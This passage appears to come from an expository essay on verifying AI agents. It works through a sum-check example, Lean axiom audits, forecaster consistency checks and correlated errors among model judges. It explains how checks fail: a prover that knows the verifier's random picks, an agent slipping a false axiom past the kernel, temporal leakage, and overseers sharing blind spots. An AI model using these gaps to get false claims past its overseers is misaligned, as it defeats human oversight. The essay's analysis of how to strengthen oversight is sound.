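A sound agent may also fail the test. If PA proves that a program halts, the program halts at some step N, and PA proves that it halts by step N. But N may be too large to write down. Goodstein sequences, for example, all reach 0, but the one that starts from 4 takes a number of steps with more than 121 million digits. For somewhat larger starting numbers, even a tower of exponents as long as a book could not express the number of steps. An agent that reasons in PA can prove that any given one of these sequences ends, but it may not be able to give a usable number of steps. Failing to produce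 a witness is a reason not to rely on a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

The overseer can set a number instead of asking for one. The owner of the ticket-buying agent could tell it to count only payments that it can prove will arrive by day 1,000. The agent would correctly prove that none will, and stop buying. Discounting had a similar effect, but a deadline is easier to check. But the agent would also refuse a ticket that pays on day 1,001.

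When a promise covers an endless series of events, the overseer can ask for a formula that limits how long each one takes. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a Π2 claim, which a consistent theory can prove even if it is false. Adding a limit, as in "for every n, request n gets a reply within 100 × n steps", makes it a Π1 claim, so a consistent theory can prove it only if it is true.

### Anchoring a consistency check

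Sometimes an overseer could calculate the right answer in principle, but doing so would take too long. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990, deals with one such case. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the protocol reduces a claim about the sum of 2^N values of a polynomial to a claim about one value at a random point. A powerful but untrusted prover does most of the computation, and a verifier checks it.

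A small example uses the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y + xy, with arithmetic modulo 97, so that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The verifier wants to know the sum of g over all choices of 0 and 1 for x and y:

```
g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5
```

The verifier could easily add up four values, but with 50 variables there would be about 10^15. Suppose that the prover claims the sum is 6. The protocol then runs as follows:

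1. The prover sends a polynomial in x, which should be g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 3x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. The true polynomial gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the prover sends 4x + 1 instead, which gives 1 + 5 = 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96 for x, say 10. The prover's polynomial gives 41, so the prover is now committed to the claim that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 41. The true value is 31.
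3. The prover sends a polynomial in y, which should be g(10,y) = 11y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 41, so the prover sends 21y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 20. The prover's polynomial gives 430, which is 42 modulo 97.
5. The verifier calculates g(10,20) for itself. The result is 230, which is 36 modulo 97. This is not 42, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover goes undetected only if one of the random numbers is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at one point at most, so the chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round and 2/97, or about 2%, overall. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound as the sum of the degrees of the variables divided by the number of elements in the field. If the verifier used the prime 2^61 − 1 instead of 97, the bound in this example would be less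 than one in 10^18.

The first four steps only compare the prover's messages with one another, and the liar passes them whatever numbers the verifier picks, so without step 5 it could get any sum accepted. Its messages in the example are exactly what an honest prover would send about a different polynomial, h(x, y) = x + y + 2xy, whose sum really is 6. They describe that polynomial correctly, much as U correctly describes a nonstandard model. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls the final check the most crucial part of the protocol and points out that it is the only time the verifier computes the polynomial itself.

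Checking one value is enough only because the prover does not know it in advance. If a lying prover knew that the verifier would pick 10 for x, it could send 54x + 73 in the first step. This passes the check, since 73 + 127 = 200, which is 6 modulo 97. It also has the true value, 31, at x = 10, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and the verifier would accept the false sum. The verifier must also reject polynomials whose degree is too high, as *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) specifies. Otherwise, a polynomial of degree 96 could give the false sum in the first step and still agree with the true polynomial at 96 of the 97 points.

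### Proof checkers

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof that the protocol is sound. Proof checkers such as Lean are now used on much of the mathematics that AI systems produce. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, even if the argument sounds convincing.

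The kernel does not check whether the axioms are true, but the command "#print axioms" lists the ones a theorem depends on. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a collection of four theorems about the equations of fluid flow, reports that this command returned only Lean's three standard axioms. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets users treat related objects as the same. If a proof had contained a gap, the list would also have included "sorryAx", Lean's placeholder for unproved steps.

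An audit of this kind reveals an extra axiom, but a person still has to judge whether it is true. Suppose an agent adds as an axiom the false statement that a search for a contradiction in Lean's own theory will succeed. If Lean's theory is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, for the same reason as with U. The kernel will accept every correct derivation from the new axiom, and the audit will list the axiom without indicating that it is false.

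Lean also leaves open whether the formal theorem means what its author says it means. This mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee kept the material private during its review. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

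Douglas and colleagues reported in early November that the committee spent the first part of its review checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The announced result was correct, but the kernel would still have accepted the weaker theorem even if the result had been wrong.

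OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also needs careful reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, and that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. A fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it, so the theorem must allow an outside force. Someone who had read only that the equations can "blow up" might think the theorem applies without one.

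### Observations and scored forecasts

For claims about the world, the outside check is an observation that the agent did not use in forming its beliefs. As in the sum-check protocol, the agent has to commit to an answer before it knows how it will be tested.

An overseer can also arrange observations that the agent would never have made. The automated advertising system, whose model had baseline sales of 34 and added 6 for each unit of spending, forecast sales correctly as long as it spent 6. If its owner made it spend 10 for a few weeks, it would forecast sales of 94, but actual sales would average 110.

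The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilistic forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting questions need a closing date, because without one no observation could count against a forecast that something will eventually happen.

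The drawback is the wait. Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency could serve as a substitute in the meantime. They tested forecasters built on eight language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten checks. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Then they compared these results with Brier scores on questions from prediction sites and on questions generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

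| Check | What it requires | Prediction sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well, while some of the others were useless on the news questions, possibly because a forecaster can pass the simpler checks without trying to predict anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation check and two others. This strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

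These correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and they arise partly because better models do better at most things. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The ten checks combined were only a little more informative than the MMLU error rates.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by having a program ask GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjust its answers to make them more consistent. The forecaster became more consistent on the targeted checks, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Training for accuracy had somewhat more effect on consistency than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model based on Qwen3-8B to forecast events. The model's guaranteed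 losses to a trader fell by 15% overall on the same kinds of checks, although it did worse on negation.

Consistency will also become less useful for comparing forecasters as more of them achieve it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checks whether models mistakenly give a higher probability to a Bitcoin price above $220,000 than to one above $200,000. Most of the models did extremely well on this and on a second check, so these checks cannot show which of those models forecast better.

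Asking about past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but it weakens the check. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn about temporal leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. This happens when information from after the supposed date of the forecast reaches the model. The model can then pass the check without forecasting well, just as a prover who knows the verifier's random numbers in advance can pass without a valid proof.

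### Models that check other models

Human overseers cannot read everything that AI systems write, so developers often use one model to check another. This helps if the second model catches the first one's errors. Condorcet's condition of independent errors matters here too, and several groups have measured how far models fall short of it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same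 option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers correct wherever they shared its mistakes. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama was more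 accurate. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Adding more judges does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

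```
effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

A thousand judges with the same correlation would still provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings. But shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different task.

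*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could tell which model was right without an answer key.

Some pairs of models make much more similar errors than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The two studies used different measures and may have used different model versions, so their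 results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that an overseer whose errors are independent of the agent's in one kind of work may make correlated errors in another.

The most detailed recent measurements come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

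```
p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))
```

These are some values for two equally accurate checkers:

| False claims each checker accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. The table suggests that choosing a more accurate checker can help more than choosing a more distantly related one. Six of the models could reason before answering, but the researchers switched this off, so the figures may not apply to systems that reason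 first.

Gorbett and colleagues also measured how many shared errors can be found without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims both models accepted in their written answers were false, but contradictions revealed only 2% to 11%.

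Analyzing the same answers more cleverly cannot guarantee finding more errors. If the other claim in a pair were true and the models' answers stayed the same, their shared error would become a correct answer. Only someone who knows which claim is true can tell the two cases apart, just as the verifier needed a value of g to distinguish g from h.

### Who checks the overseer?

Nobody has proved the overseer sound either. The set theorist who supplies Con(ZFC) relies on axioms stronger than ZFC, and a committee that approves a formal definition relies on its own understanding of the subject. A second overseer could check the first, but it would need checking too.

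*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent should rely on experience instead of a proof that its reasoning is sound. On this view, the agent can't derive soundness from its axioms, so it has to treat soundness as a belief about how its symbols relate to the world, test that belief and revise it when it fails. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling will draw wrong conclusions in some games and can learn from them. In the discussion below the post, a critic replies that an agent with this extra belief is in effect using a stronger system, which it still has no reason to trust, so the same problem arises for the stronger system.

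The proposal describes well how people come to trust their reasoning about chess or bridges, where errors have visible effects. It doesn't help the ticket buyer, because no observation will ever contradict the buyer's false belief. Only another reasoner's argument can reveal that error, and the other reasoner may be wrong.

Oversight can be worth having even if it isn't certain to catch every error. Suppose that each of three overseers misses 20% of an agent's errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The combination is then far more reliable than the agent or any single overseer.

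This depends on the overseers missing errors independently, which the measurements give reason to doubt. Suppose instead that none of the three can detect 10% of the agent's errors, and that each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20%, so they look the same as before when tested separately. But together they miss 10.1% of the errors, and adding more overseers of the same type will never bring the figure below 10%.

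A person who checked a random sample of the agent's work against the facts could discover this, because they would find more than ten times as many missed errors as they would expect if errors were independent. That person will make mistakes too, but those mistakes would hide the problem only if they were largely on the same cases as the overseers' mistakes.
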